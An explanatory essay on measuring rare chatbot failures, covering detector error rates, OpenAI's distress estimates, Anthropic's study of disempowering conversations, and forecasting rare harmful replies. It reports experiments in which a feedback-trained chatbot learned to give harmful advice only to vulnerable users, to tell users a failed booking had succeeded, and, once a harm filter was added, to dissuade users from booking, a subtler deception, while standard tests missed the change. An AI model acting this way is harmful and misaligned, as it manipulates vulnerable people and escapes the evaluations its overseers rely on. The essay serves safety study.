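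Suppose that 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thinking. These are invented results for two detectors:

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False alarms among other messages | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Real cases flagged | 450 | 250 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,000 | 50 |
| Precision | 31% | 83% |

Most of the sensitive detector's flags are wrong, even though it wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless messages, because harmless messages are far more common than the ones it is meant to catch. Those targeted messages make up 0.05% of the total, but an analyst who counted flags would estimate 0.145% with the sensitive detector and 0.03% with the strict one.

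An analyst who knows a detector's error rates can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the sensitive detector, this gives (0.00145 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.05%. But if the analyst wrongly believes that the false-alarm rate is 0.08% instead of 0.1%, the estimate is 0.07%, nearly 50% higher. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly. It does not publish its detectors' recall or precision, so outsiders can't tell how large the error might be.

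When a company uses a detector to get help for someone, a missed case may be a person whom nobody contacts. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report of such failures. People also have to review false alarms, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a billion messages would produce a million of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

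### Criticism from outside

Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has warned against relying on AI companies' own analyses. Raicu quotes his argument that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's post partly fits this description, since OpenAI highlights a 65% to 80% reduction in bad replies in the subtitle and never gives the rate in ordinary use. But OpenAI also published an unflattering figure it could have withheld, the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning.

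Selective publication is a bigger problem for comparisons over time. OpenAI says its definitions and tools will change, so later figures may not be comparable with these. A company that chooses both the definition and the publication date could report a fall in distress when only the definition had changed. Publishing the old and new measures together for a few months would prevent this.

OpenAI's estimates also combine all users, so they can't show whether ChatGPT responds worse to teenagers or to people who write in less common languages. Outside testers can examine one group more closely. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a child safety organisation, found that the chatbot failed in five key areas. Tests like these can reveal faults that affect teenagers, but not how often those faults occur in ordinary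 use.

### A chatbot that singled out 2% of users

A low failure rate is less reassuring if the failures fall on the people least able to cope with them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a chatbot to win approval can produce this pattern without anyone intending it.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. In their main test of targeting, it acted as a therapist for simulated users with problems such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence. The training repeated four steps:

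1. A language model wrote a description of each user and an opening message. The chatbot saw both, as if it remembered the user from earlier conversations.
2. The chatbot replied, and another model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs down.
4. They trained the chatbot to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely.

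When every simulated user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to do so within a few rounds. The researchers then had only 2% of the users reward this, and described those users in ways that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and preferred good advice. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll explains that the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% but treated the other 98% much as it had before training.

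One comparison paired the same message with two different descriptions of the user, a restaurant owner. In the message, he described shouting at his staff and his wife and asked for help. When the description said he was willing to explore the causes of his anger, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to help him do so. When it said he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, the chatbot told him his staff and family were weak and he should assert his dominance.

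A simple calculation shows why the vulnerable group can be so small. Let q be the probability, given what the chatbot knows about a user, that this user will reward harmful advice. If harmful advice gains a points of approval from such a user and loses b points with anyone else, it pays on average when

qa > (1 − q)b

If the chatbot has no information about individual users, q is 2% for everybody, and harmful advice increases expected reward only if a is more than 49 times b. But if the descriptions reveal who is vulnerable, q is close to 1 for those users and close to 0 for the rest, so targeting the vulnerable users increases expected reward however few they are.

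A forum post about the experiment, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports that the amount of harmful behaviour vulnerable users encountered barely changed as their share of the population changed. It suggests that the effect depends on the absolute number of examples. If so, a large user base makes the problem worse, since even 0.01% of 800 million users is 80,000 people.

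Hiding the users' vulnerability made the targeting less accurate but did not stop it. In one variation, half the users were vulnerable, but both groups had the same descriptions and opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. In another variation, the descriptions differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use favourite colour faster than it had learned to use gullibility. A tester who calculated separate failure rates by age, sex or illness would probably not have found that pattern.

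The average failure rate would not have revealed much either, because harm confined to the vulnerable 2% could raise it by at most two percentage points.

### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Some of the sycophancy questions test whether a model changes a correct quiz answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences. Neither test contains the cues the chatbot had used to identify vulnerable users, so it mostly behaved as it did with everyone else. In the experiments with a mixed population of therapy users, its scores were about the same as before training.

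A tester could add such cues to the questions. In replies to comments on the post, the researchers said they expected this to reveal some of the harmful behaviour but probably not all of it.

Adding ordinary safety data to the chatbot's training made its harmful behaviour harder to see. Test scores improved, but the behaviour barely decreased, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the total.

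The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the therapy setting the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In a separate task, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers added the filter, it instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as deception.

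The experiment shows that targeting can arise but doesn't measure how often it does in commercial chatbots. The researchers simulated all the users and designed the vulnerable ones to reward harmful advice. Llama-3-8B is also much weaker than current models. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one model. A more capable chatbot might be better at recognising vulnerable users, but it might also have safety training that is harder to undo.

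### Evidence from real conversations

The best evidence from a deployed chatbot comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

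Anthropic found that about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. The rate was one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. These ratings measure risk rather than confirmed harm. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a likely lower bound because people seldom return to a chatbot to report what happened.

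The overall rates hide large differences between topics. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, and leaving those conversations out would raise the average by about two-thirds without changing how Claude treats people who ask about their relationships.

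The severe rates are also sensitive to errors by the AI model that rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a moderate case rated as severe is still within one level. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If the model had mistakenly rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would account for about half of the severe cases it reported.

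Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to harm the user got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. But it was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they hadn't realised it was false.

This supports an assumption behind the experiment with simulated users, that some real people reward replies that are bad for them. It doesn't show that Claude learned to target such people. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to predict which replies people will prefer. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and kept the reply that this model ranked highest. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so at least this preference model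 did not strongly favor them.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Risky topics became more common, which explains part of the increase, but the rate also rose within those topics. The people who rate conversations may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The study could not track users across conversations, so it doesn't show whether the severe cases involve many people once or a few people repeatedly. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

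### Forecasting rare replies

Small tests before release usually miss rare failures. A one-in-a-million failure would happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries, but it has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000. If a test of 10,000 queries finds no failures, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

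*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test query. A chatbot's replies vary, so a query that got a safe reply once might get a harmful one on another attempt. The probability of a harmful reply on any given attempt is the query's *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by sending the same query many times, or calculate the probability of one specific harmful reply directly from the model.

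In a larger set of queries, the riskiest one tends to have a higher elicitation probability. The researchers found that this increase often follows a regular pattern, which they use to forecast the risk in a much larger set. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line

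log S = aψ + b

where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n queries, which they convert back into a probability.

With invented numbers, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have one of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries:

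| Number of queries | Expected elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

In a test of 1,000 queries with one reply each, the tester would almost certainly have seen no failures.

The total risk also depends on the many queries with low probabilities. If each query gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

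1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million elicitation probability, this is about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used small samples of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in larger samples. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on samples of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

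Across all sample sizes and models in the main test, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

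Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses replies that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing that term.

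The forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of query after release as in the test. Attackers who change tactics after each refusal break this assumption, as do ordinary users who find new uses for a chatbot. The larger sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test. A billion queries is 100,000 times as many as 10,000, and nobody knows whether the straight-line trend continues that far.

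The method can also miss harm that a chatbot causes only to particular users. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice to only one user in 100,000, because of something it remembers about them. A random sample of queries from 1,000 users would have a 99% chance of including none of the affected users. The ten highest scores would then all come from unaffected users, and the forecast would describe only their risk.
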